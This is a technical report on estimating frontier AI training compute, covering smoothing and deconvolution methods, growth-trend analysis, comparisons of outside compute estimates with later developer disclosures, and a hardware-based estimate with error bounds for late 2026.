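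Fitting a single trend line to many years of data has hidden a real change in growth rate before. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models, defined as those in the top ten by compute at release, had grown by a factor of 5.3 a year since 2010. It then compared this line with lines that could change slope or jump, using a score that rewards a good fit but penalises extra parameters. A line with a slowdown around 2018 fitted much better, with growth of 4.2 times a year afterwards. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems with unusually large compute totals, lowered that later rate to 3.3. Even with 14 years of data, the estimated date of the slowdown was uncertain by almost three years.

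### Smoothing while working backwards

The chip example in the previous section needed a way to rule out absurd histories, such as negative deliveries in one quarter and 250,000 chips in the next. Regularised deconvolution does this by choosing the history x that minimises

Σ (y_t − predicted y_t)² + λ × Σ (x_(t+1) − 2x_t + x_(t−1))²

The first sum measures how badly the history fits the records. The second adds up squared second differences, which measure how sharply the history bends and are zero for a straight line. λ sets the smoothing strength. When λ is zero, the result is the unstable exact inverse, and as λ grows, the history approaches a straight line.

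In the chip example, the true history was a steady 100,000 chips a quarter, and one wrong record of 101,000 installations produced the wild estimates. In thousands of chips, those estimates fit the records exactly, but their squared second differences add up to 421,200, so their total is 421,200λ. The steady history misses one record by 1 and its second differences are all zero, so its total is 1. Even very light smoothing therefore favors the steady history, which has the lower total whenever λ exceeds 1/421,200, or about 0.000002.

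It is harder to tell whether growth changed suddenly or gradually. If the growth rate changes by four units, penalising the square of each bend gives a penalty of 4² = 16 for a single bend but 4 for four one-unit bends. The estimate therefore turns a sudden change into a gradual one. Trend filtering penalises absolute values instead, so the penalty is 4 either way and the choice depends on which version fits the records better. Its estimates tend to have a few sharp bends with smooth stretches between them. That could suit AI compute, where a new cluster or training method can change the growth rate quickly.

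An analyst can also smooth by stopping an iterative method early. Goldstein and colleagues did this in 2009 to reconstruct influenza infections from records of deaths. They adapted the Richardson-Lucy algorithm, which astronomers had used to sharpen blurred images. It starts from a smooth guess, predicts what the records should look like, and multiplies each value in the guess by a weighted average of the ratios between actual and predicted records:

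new x_t = old x_t × Σ w_k × (actual y_(t+k) / predicted y_(t+k))

The effects of the latest periods have only partly reached the records, so for these periods the analyst divides the sum by the share of the weights observed so far. *COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention portfolio effectiveness and risk communication predominance* gives this version. *Reconstructing COVID-19 incidences from positive RT-PCR tests by deconvolution* reports that repeating the step brings the predictions closer to the data, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

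In the chip example, a reasonable first guess is 100,000 deliveries every quarter. The first record is 1 per cent above what that guess predicts, and the others match. Only a tenth of the first quarter's deliveries affect that record, so the first step raises the estimate for that quarter by a tenth of 1 per cent, to 100,100. The exact inverse raised it to 110,000. Many more steps would eventually fit the error too, so the number of steps controls the smoothing, as λ does. A common rule is to stop once the remaining misfit is about as large as the noise in the records.

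Some researchers also smooth the data before applying a method of this kind, as *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* does with daily case counts. The resulting estimates fluctuate less, but the extra smoothing also blurs real changes further.

### The last few values

A smoothness penalty works best in the middle of a series, where later records also constrain each value. Fewer records constrain the estimates at the end. Jahja and colleagues started with trend filtering based on fourth differences, which joins cubic curves, and added two restrictions because such curves can swing sharply at their ends.

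The first forces the last three estimates onto a straight line. The second penalizes day-to-day changes more heavily towards the present. It weights each squared change by 1/F, where F is the probability that a case has been reported by now. With the delays in the chip example, F would be 0.1 for the newest quarter and 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 for the three quarters before it, so the weights on the last four changes, starting with the newest, would be 10, 2.5, 1.25 and 1.

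They tested the method on the 50 US states and the 200 largest counties, making estimates for dates between October 2020 and June 2021. For each date they used only the data available that day, in the version published then. They compared the results with estimates made from the much fuller data of August 2021. Each restriction improved accuracy considerably, and using both worked best.

They also tested estimates based on the faster signals alone. A simple average of these estimates was more accurate than deconvolution for infections up to six days back. The two were about equal at seven days, and deconvolution was better from eight days on. The average was rarely the best method in a given case, but it was never the worst. Even so, the extra smoothing at the end of the series improved accuracy more than the added signals did.

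These tests may overstate the method's accuracy, because nobody knew the true number of infections. The reference values also came from a deconvolution with the same basic assumptions about delays, so the comparison measures how much early estimates change and could miss errors common to both.

The second restriction would have to be changed for AI compute. It pulls the newest values towards no change, which is sensible for infections because they rise and fall. In a series that grows fivefold a year, it would make the estimates lag, as the trailing average does. Penalising departures from the usual growth rate on the logarithmic scale would avoid this, but it would again pull the estimates towards the old growth rate.

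### Why economists revise their latest estimates

Economists have measured how unreliable the end of a smoothed series can be in their estimates of the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and its long-run trend. Central banks want the gap for the current quarter, so they need the trend at the end of the series. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, found that later revisions to the gap were about as large as the gap itself.

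They estimated the gap with eight methods, using American output data as published in each quarter from the mid-1960s to 1997, then repeated the calculation with the data available in early 2000. One of the eight was the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which uses the same penalty on squared second differences as above but has no delays to undo. Its original estimates had a correlation of only 0.49 with the final ones. Five of the methods originally put the economy on the wrong side of trend more than 40 per cent of the time.

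To find the cause, Orphanides and van Norden also ran each method on the final data only up to the quarter being estimated, which removes the effect of corrections to the published figures. Most of the revision remained, because later quarters had changed the estimated trend. For example, a straight trend line fitted at the bottom of the 1975 recession showed output far below trend, but the same method later put that quarter's output almost exactly on trend.

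Adding information on inflation did not make the estimates more reliable. It could have helped in principle, but the larger models had more parameters to estimate, and errors in those parameters offset the gain. A nowcast of training compute that adds chip sales or cluster records could have the same problem, with far fewer past cases to learn from. For two of the four methods with calculated error bars, the revisions were significantly larger than the error bars implied.

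The newest figures for frontier compute can themselves change a great deal, which is a bigger problem than it is for output. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The next day, in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov reconsidered his guess that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. His new assumptions imply about a quarter of that.

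A straight-line fit is especially sensitive to a change in the newest figure. With 12 models, the newest one has a weight of about 0.31 in the line's end value, compared with 0.08 in a plain average. Cutting the newest figure fourfold would lower the line's estimate of current compute by a factor of 1.5, but the average by a factor of only 1.1.

### Choosing the strength on old copies of the data

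Many programs choose the smoothing strength by cross-validation. They hide some values, predict them from the rest and keep the setting with the smallest error. Most hidden values have neighbours on both sides. If the trend is straight, a two-year average centred on a hidden value has no bias, because the lower values of older models and the higher values of newer ones cancel out, but a two-year average that ends today is too low by a factor of five. Ordinary cross-validation can therefore select far too much smoothing for the latest value.

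Jahja and colleagues used ordinary cross-validation to set the main penalty, but not the extra penalty at the end of the series. To set that one, they treated each of several earlier days as the present, predicted the next day's cases and compared the predictions with the actual counts. They also chose between methods using every tenth date and kept the other dates for the final test, so that a method could not score well just because it suited the dates used to choose it.

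For AI compute, the equivalent is to take old vintages of a model database, estimate the frontier on each vintage's date with several window lengths, and compare the results with later vintages. An old vintage has the gaps and errors that an analyst faced at the time. Cutting off today's database at a past date would include compute figures that appeared long afterwards, so short windows would contain more models than they did at the time, and the estimates would look too accurate.

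Such a test is unlikely to identify the best window precisely. Errors in successive estimates tend to be similar, because successive windows contain most of the same models. In the output gap study, the correlation between one quarter's revision and the next ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. At a correlation of 0.9, 20 quarterly tests contain about as much information as two independent ones. That might be enough to reject a two-year average, but not to choose between a six-month and an eight-month one. Comparing a few simple methods is safer than searching hundreds of settings for the one that happened to do best.

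### Did frontier compute growth slow in 2025–26?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, shows training compute for frontier language models growing by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. An earlier Epoch AI summary gives the same rate, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the rate at 4.8, and Epoch's 2025 projections used 4.6. These differences are well within the uncertainty. The number of models included also matters little, since Epoch AI found no significant difference in growth between the top 5, 10 and 15.

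None of these rates rules out a recent slowdown. If growth had stopped at the end of 2025, a line fitted to evenly spaced models from 2020 to 2026 would still show growth of 4.6x a year. If the yearly growth factor had instead halved to 2.5, the line would show 4.8x. Both are well within Epoch's interval.

The dashboard's trend may not extend into 2026. The dashboard lists total growth of about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take about 5.7 years at fivefold growth per year. Counting from January 2020, that period ends in autumn 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4, which was still the largest known run in Epoch's summary. The 10,000 figure may be rough or outdated, but it would also fit a database with few compute figures for 2026.

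Looking only at recent models doesn't settle the matter either. For a line fitted to h years of data, the standard error of the growth rate, in orders of magnitude a year, is

0.5 × √(12 / (6h³))

After one year the standard error is 0.71 orders of magnitude a year, so a measured fivefold growth rate would be within one standard error of both no growth and 25-fold growth. Real data give a similarly wide range. In Epoch's 2024 study, training compute for notable models grew 4.4-fold a year over the 27 months since Epoch's previous analysis, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 11.8. If six models a year get compute figures, an analyst would need about 2.8 years of data after a change in growth to separate fivefold from 2.5-fold growth by two standard errors. For a slowdown in mid-2025, that would mean waiting until spring 2028.

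Evidence about particular models is more informative. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. This broke with the pattern of earlier GPT generations, each of which was about 100 times larger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing the pattern would have required 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining. GPT-4.5 had been an attempt to keep scaling up. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect describing the aim as "another 10x jump" that needed more chips than any one cluster could provide.

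Epoch attributes the reversal to new reinforcement learning methods, which made post-training much more productive and so changed where extra compute was most useful. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Epoch roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million and still match the original model's performance.

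OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it didn't because larger models make post-training experiments slower and more expensive, good training tasks were scarce, and competitors were pressuring it to release something soon. OpenAI had enough money for compute, and its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The final training run may therefore have shrunk while the whole programme grew.

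Whether this counts as a slowdown depends on which models the analyst follows. Frontier training compute is a running maximum, so GPT-5 cannot lower it. But Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which amounts to growth of at most 1.6 times a year. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. The models with the most compute, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, often did not perform best.

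This seems to have continued at Anthropic in 2026, since some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP advanced the state of the art, according to IT之家. Their compute was under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, which came out earlier. But a single much larger Claude model would raise the compute frontier.

The largest known runs show at most a mild slowdown up to mid-2025. Estimated training compute grew from 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in July 2025, a factor of 4.0 a year. With an error of 0.5 orders of magnitude in each estimate, the standard error of that growth rate is a factor of two, so the rate is compatible with the long-run trend.

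In September 2025, Epoch expected compute growth to recover. It reasoned that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total, after which tripling it would nearly triple the whole run. It also noted that OpenAI was adding large clusters. Company spending since then gives the forecast some support. In You's analysis, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But developers can spend the extra money on experiments and serving customers instead of larger training runs, as OpenAI apparently did in 2025.

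Growth may slow later because, according to another Epoch AI analysis, each tenfold increase in a developer's computing capacity adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it. The developer first has to build data centres and power plants. Developers can postpone the effect on training runs by giving those runs a larger share of their chips.

The best-performing models' compute therefore grew much more slowly than fivefold a year from 2023 to 2025. For the largest runs since mid-2025, there is too little evidence to distinguish fivefold from 2.5-fold annual growth. An analyst who extends the trend from Grok 4 to December 2026 should try both rates. Over those 17 months, compute would grow by a factor of about 10 at the fivefold rate and less than 4 at the 2.5-fold rate.

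## How accurate have outside estimates proved when better figures appeared?

The smoothing examples used a typical error of half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three, for compute estimates. Outsiders can check that assumption only when a developer publishes a better figure, which seldom happens for closed models. In the few such cases, outsiders could get very close once the developer had revealed the model's size and training data. When they had only indirect clues, their known errors were overestimates, one by a factor of more than three.

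### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

The largest recent test came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that outsiders overestimate the compute behind Claude. He put most Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP, and many well below. According to LessWrong user backslashN, McCandlish then clarified that the totals include post-training and reinforcement learning. Without that clarification, the totals might have covered only half of a model's compute or less.

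The size of Anthropic's budget may be one reason for the overestimates. At 40 per cent of an H100's 16-bit peak, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. That is 1.4 per cent of the nearly $10 billion that, according to You, Anthropic spent on computing from July to September 2026.

Developers usually keep training totals secret for competitive reasons. IT之家 reports that McCandlish accepted the competitive disadvantage of disclosure because he thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. He argued that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses some highly capable models, and since June Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10^25 for large developers. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic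 data and reinforcement learning.

The statement doesn't specify which models it covers. The article in 机器之心 lists five Claude models from 2026: Mythos Preview (April), Fable 5 (June), Fable 5.1 (August), Opus 5.5 (September) and Fable 5.2. All five could be above 10^26 FLOP and the statement would still be true if Anthropic released at least six others below it. "Most" counts a small model the same as the flagship, so the statement sets no upper limit on the largest Claude model's training compute.

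It also gives only an upper limit on training compute. Models trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and 9 × 10^24 FLOP would both fall below it.

It is also uncertain how Anthropic counted operations. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If Anthropic instead counted two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation, a model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 8-bit operations would count as 9 × 10^25. When a model was built by training an older one further, it is unclear whether Anthropic counted the runs separately or together. If the first run used 8 × 10^25 FLOP and a later one added 5 × 10^25, each run would be under the limit, but the finished model's total would be 1.3 × 10^26.

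### Nesov's estimate and how he revised it

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, based his original 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series on a remark Anthropic made in December 2024. The company said that a planned cluster would have five times the computing power used to train its current leading models. Nesov took the cluster to be equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, so a fifth of it was 50,000. Running for three months at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak, these would perform

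50,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Nesov himself noted that the remark was ambiguous. Opus 4 was not out yet, so "current" could have meant an older model.

To get from compute to model size, he assumed 120 training tokens per active parameter. If k is that ratio, then D = kN, and the operation count becomes

C ≈ 6 × N × kN = 6kN²

A model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 120 tokens per parameter would have about 650 billion parameters. He calculated the cost of serving a model that size to customers and found that the implied profit margin agreed with published claims about Anthropic's margins.

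After McCandlish's statement, Nesov revised these assumptions in a comment under backslashN's post. He now guesses that Anthropic trained in 16-bit arithmetic, on the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, with 60 tokens per active parameter. Half as many chips at half the speed give a quarter of the FLOP he estimated before, and his estimate of the model's size falls to about 450 billion active parameters.

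He also lowered his assumed utilisation of the chips that serve customers, from 60–70 per cent to perhaps 40 per cent. This doesn't affect the training total. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so with the old utilisation its estimated profit margin would have been too high. Lower utilisation raises the estimated cost of serving and brings the margin back down.

Many other revisions would fit the same ceiling. In his comment, Nesov also considers a model half the original size, which would need a serving utilisation of about 30 per cent to match the margins. The last row of the table shows another possibility, in which Anthropic used much less text and kept the model as large as Nesov first thought.

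| Assumptions | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's original guess | 120 | 650 billion | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Half-size model | 120 | 325 billion | 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Nesov's revised guess | 60 | 450 billion | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Same size, less text | 30 | 650 billion | 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

The lower three totals are within 5 per cent of each other, so we could hardly distinguish these models even with an exact FLOP figure. A ceiling is less useful still, because any total below it would fit. But it does rule out some explanations. For example, changing only the number format, with the same chips and three months, gives about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still above the ceiling.

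All this assumes that the ceiling applies to the Opus 4 series. Nesov thinks it probably covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5, while the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more compute. If he is right about Opus 4, his original estimate was too high by a factor of more than three. The factor is more than three because the estimate covered only the initial training, while the ceiling includes post-training, but its exact size is unknown. His revised figure is also an estimate, so it can't show how far off the first one was.

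The statement about models already released also led Nesov to cut his forecast for a future one by a factor of four, because he had used similar assumptions for both. He had expected a frontier model of 2027 to need 6 × 10^27 FLOP of 8-bit pretraining, and he now expects about 1.5 × 10^27 in 16-bit. Averaging his estimates for several models would not have removed such an error.

Dividing every estimate for a closed model by four would be a mistake. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures. If it does, estimates based on capability would be too high for Claude but could be about right for other companies' models.

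### Epoch's estimates for Claude

A list of models above 10^25 FLOP from Epoch AI gives figures for four earlier Claude models.

| Model | Epoch's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Anthropic's comments on cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Speculative, partly from the likely size of the Sonnet models |

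McCandlish spoke only about models released in 2026, and these four are older. We can check the Opus 4 figure against his statement only if a later Opus model below the ceiling reused Opus 4's pretraining, as Nesov has suggested. In that case Epoch's figure was at least 1.5 times too high, which is a small error for an estimate marked as speculative. The 90 per cent interval for that grade would run from about 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, so almost any answer would have fallen within it.

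Anthropic's comments on the cost of the two Sonnet models allow a partial check of their compute estimates. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Converting that into compute requires several guesses. If the sum was $40 million and an H100 cost $4 an hour, Anthropic bought 10 million chip-hours. At 30 per cent of the 16-bit peak, those chips would perform about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. With $80 million, $2 an hour and 50 per cent of the 8-bit peak, the total would be 1.4 × 10^26. Epoch's benchmark estimate is comfortably within this range, but the range spans a factor of 13, so an estimate three times as high would also have fallen within it.

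The comparison is cleaner for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In February 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, grouped it with a new generation of models trained with about 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic contacted him, he wrote in a correction, quoted in Willison (2025), that the company does not class the model with those trained on 10^26 FLOP and that training it cost tens of millions of dollars. Mollick's figure was therefore too high, but estimating by how much requires the same guesses about prices and utilisation.

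The agreement between Epoch's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Anthropic's comments doesn't count as a success, because Epoch derived the figure from such comments, which it took to imply between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Any comparison of old estimates with later disclosures has to check whether the estimates were based on what the company had already said.

### Two cases with a number on both sides

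Meta announced in April 2024 that it was still training a Llama 3 model with over 400 billion parameters, and that it had trained the smaller models in the family on more than 15 trillion tokens. An analyst who assumed the same amount of data for the larger model could have estimated its training compute as 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. In July, Meta's technical report on Llama 3.1 405B gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is higher by a factor of only 1.06. Because this estimate was reconstructed in hindsight, it shows that the public figures allowed a close estimate but doesn't prove that any particular analyst made one.

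DeepSeek-R1 was harder to estimate because DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3 and at first said little about how much training this involved. In January 2025, Epoch AI's Ege Erdil estimated that this stage cost about $1 million. In September, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that it cost $294,000, for 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, including work on an experimental version called R1-Zero. Erdil's estimate was about 3.4 times the reported cost.

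That error hardly affects the estimate for the whole model. DeepSeek had already reported that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, so the estimated total was $6.6 million and the reported total $5.9 million, a difference of 12 per cent. The same error would matter much more for a recent model that uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If an analyst overestimated the cost of reinforcement learning for such a model by a factor of 3.4, the total would be 2.2 times too high.

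| Model | Estimate | Developer's later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, from facts public in April 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, July 2024 | 1.06 times too low |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning only | About $1 million, January 2025 | $294,000, September 2025 | 3.4 times too high |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 10^26 FLOP, February 2025 | Below 10^26 FLOP, by March 2025 | Too high, factor unknown |
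| Claude Opus 4 series | 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 2026 | Below 10^26 FLOP if the statement covers it, December 2026 | If so, more than 3 times too high |

GPT-4 and Grok 4 are missing from the table because OpenAI and xAI have not published their training compute totals. Comparing older outside estimates with newer ones would show how much the estimates had changed, but not how accurate they were.

### What a proper test would look like

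These cases came up by chance. In a planned test, the analyst would save the model database and the chip and cluster data as they stood on one date, and use nothing newer. The analyst would then estimate frontier training compute on that date, and the compute of each leading model without a developer's figure, with a 90 per cent interval for each estimate. The analyst would have to record all this, including the rules for what counts as training compute, before any of the missing figures were disclosed. After a fixed wait of perhaps two years, the analyst would score the estimates against whatever the developers had disclosed.

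An analyst can run the same test without waiting by using old versions of the data, but will already know some of the answers and may favour a method that happens to reproduce them. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each compute figure, which helps to separate developers' figures from Epoch's own.

The error of each estimate is best measured on the logarithmic scale:

e = log10(estimate / disclosed figure)

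The average of e shows whether the method tends to be too high or too low, and the typical size of e shows how far off it usually is. Both should be compared with the results of a simple benchmark, such as taking the largest figure known at the time and assuming it grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. Using satellite images and customs records is worth the extra work only if it produces more accurate estimates than this benchmark.

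Counting how often the 90 per cent intervals contained the disclosed figure is a weak test when there are few cases. With ten disclosures, a well-calibrated estimator would have seven or fewer hits only about 7 per cent of the time, so a result that low would be suspicious. But an overconfident estimator whose intervals contained the figure only 70 per cent of the time would still pass 38 per cent of such tests, with eight or more hits.

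An estimator could also pass by making every interval very wide. The interval score, a standard measure in forecasting where lower is better, prevents this by adding the interval's width to a penalty for missing the true value. For 90 per cent intervals, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval. The table shows the score for the three interval widths in Epoch's grades, with all distances in orders of magnitude.

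| Interval | Score if the estimate is off by a factor of 1.2 | Score if it is off by a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times either way | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 times either way | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 31 times either way | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The narrow interval scores best when the estimate is good and worst when it is off by a factor of four.

Disclosures like McCandlish's give only a ceiling, so they need a different score, such as the probability that the estimate implied for values below that ceiling. Suppose Nesov had attached a 90 per cent interval to his estimate of 3 × 10^26, with a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. If the interval had extended three times either way, the probability of a total below 10^26 would have been 5 per cent. With ten times either way it would have been 22 per cent, and with 31 times 30 per cent. The disclosure would therefore have been a clear failure for the estimate only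 if the interval had been narrow.

Some forecasts will be impossible to check when they come due. In mid-2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, now less than a month away. The projection counts only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, and it can estimate very few of the closed models from 2026. If the database shows ten such models in January, the forecast may have been too high, or the other 20 may exist but lack compute estimates. McCandlish's statement suggests the forecast was too high, but it covers only one company.

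### Why the disclosed cases are a biased sample

Developers decide which figures to publish, and their reasons may be related to the errors in outside estimates. Anthropic corrected outside estimates for Claude in 2025 and again in 2026, and both times the estimates were too high. The second correction also supported its case for a lower legal threshold. If outsiders underestimated a company's compute, the company might have less reason to correct them, unless it wanted to impress investors.

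Suppose, for example, that outsiders overestimate half of all models by a factor of three and underestimate the other half by the same factor, so that they are right on average. If companies correct 40 per cent of the overestimates and 10 per cent of the underestimates, four out of five disclosures will reveal an overestimate. On average, the estimates in the disclosed cases would be too high by a factor of 1.9. An analyst who divided the remaining estimates by that factor to correct them would make them too low.

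The models with exact figures are also unusual because Meta and DeepSeek disclosed both their size and the amount of training data. An error of 6 per cent for Llama is therefore weak evidence of how accurate estimates are for a closed model, for which both numbers are missing. Disclosures also take time, so these cases mostly test estimates of older models, trained before reinforcement learning and repeated further training made up so much of total training compute.

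When some companies never disclose their figures, a planned test can still show how much the missing figures matter. Suppose the analyst picks 20 flagship models at the start, developers later publish figures for five of them, and four of the five fall inside the analyst's intervals. The hit rate among those five is 80 per cent, but the rate for all 20 could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if the intervals missed all 15 undisclosed figures, to 95 per cent, if they contained them all.

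## How large was frontier training compute in late 2026, and how uncertain is the estimate?

The largest AI model released by 5 December 2026 probably took between 1 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train, though anything from 3 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 is plausible. These figures combine an estimate from hardware with a trend from older models. They cover the whole final training run and count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, as Epoch AI does.

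Outsiders cannot directly count the operations used to train the newest closed models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose model size, data size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

### The floor

Frontier training compute is at least as large as that of any released model. The highest published estimate for a released model is Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, released in July 2025.

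This lower bound is uncertain because the figure is itself an estimate. If its 90 per cent interval extends a factor of ten in either direction, as in Epoch's middle grade, there is a 5 per cent chance that the true total was below 5 × 10^25. Meta published a total of 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, which gives a more certain but much lower bound.

### The ceiling

An upper bound on training compute must be estimated from the chips that the best-equipped developer had during training. If that developer released a model in late November 2026 after four months of training and then three months of testing, the midpoint of training was around 1 July.

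OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. With more efficient chips, that would be roughly four times their computing power a year earlier. At that rate, OpenAI's fleet would have doubled to about 3.5 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. Some of the forecast capacity may belong to cloud companies that run the models for their own customers, and the developers may be unable to train on those chips.

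Estimating from spending gives a somewhat lower number than assuming fourfold growth. Long rental contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour in August 2025, according to a survey that Epoch AI cites, and rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent by May 2026. At $1.70 to $2.10 an hour, the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026 would pay for an average of 2.7 to 3.4 million H100-equivalents over the year. Fourfold growth from 1.74 million would give an average of 3.8 million.

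Three million chips is a reasonable figure for mid-2026, between the two. That would have been 13 to 16 per cent of the world's working AI chips, close to the 10 to 15 per cent that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2025. At the same prices, the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter, according to You, would rent 2.2 to 2.7 million chips.

Google might have had as much compute as OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks it quite plausible that DeepMind had more research compute than OpenAI in 2025, because Google makes its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. If DeepMind's fleet grew as fast as the world's stock of AI compute, it had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, but the uncertainty in Epoch's starting figure alone gives a range of 1.6 to 4.1 million.

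If a developer put 3 million H100-equivalents on one run for 120 days at 35 per cent utilisation, it would reach

3,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 1.04 × 10^7 ≈ 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP

No developer could train on its whole fleet without cutting off its customers. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025, so a more realistic ceiling assumes half the fleet, which gives 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

SpaceXAI's ceiling is lower, although it owns the largest site. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the whole Memphis campus at 1.29 gigawatts of IT power and 670,000 chips. But SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and Google rents another 110,000. If all the rented chips are in Memphis, SpaceXAI keeps about 235,000 there. Even if those are all Blackwells, which count as about 2.5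 H100s each, they could perform only 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 120 days.

### A central estimate from hardware

Most of the gap between the floor and the ceiling depends on the share of the fleet used for the run. Denain and Wu estimated that all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 together took 9.6 per cent of its research compute spending. If research gets half of all compute, that is 4.8 per cent of the year's total. If the largest run took half of that and lasted 120 days, it would have occupied about 7 per cent of the fleet during that time. The same calculation with MiniMax's higher ratio gives 17 per cent. Meta used 13 per cent of its laboratory's chips for Llama 4 Behemoth, while most Claude models of 2026 needed less than 3 per cent of Anthropic's.

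A typical share might therefore be 5 per cent, but the frontier depends on the developer with the largest run. Suppose three developers have fleets of similar size and typical shares of 5 per cent, each uncertain by a factor of 3. If half the variance is common to all three because they respond to the same research and market, the largest share has a median of about 9 per cent. The estimate uses 10 per cent.

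| Input | Central value | Evidence | One-standard-deviation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, mid-2026 | 3 million H100-equivalents | Power at end of 2025, growth forecasts and spending plans from 2026 | 1.3 |
| Share on the run | 10 per cent | Spending from 2024–25, a few known runs | 3 |
| Utilisation | 35 per cent of 16-bit peak | Typical large runs | 1.3 |
| Run length | 120 days | Assumed; the trend in training times suggests up to 7.5 months | 1.5 |

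Multiplying the inputs gives 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The errors assigned to the inputs are also judgements, but most have some basis. For example, Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 implies a standard deviation of about 1.2, and growth since then adds to the uncertainty.

### How the errors combine

Errors that multiply become errors that add on a logarithmic scale. If they are independent, their variances add as well:

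(ln f)² = (ln 1.3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.5)² ≈ 1.51

This gives ln f ≈ 1.23, so one standard deviation of the total error is a factor of about 3.4. A 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, a factor of 3.4^1.645, or about 7.5. The hardware estimate then runs from 1.4 × 10^26 to 8.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

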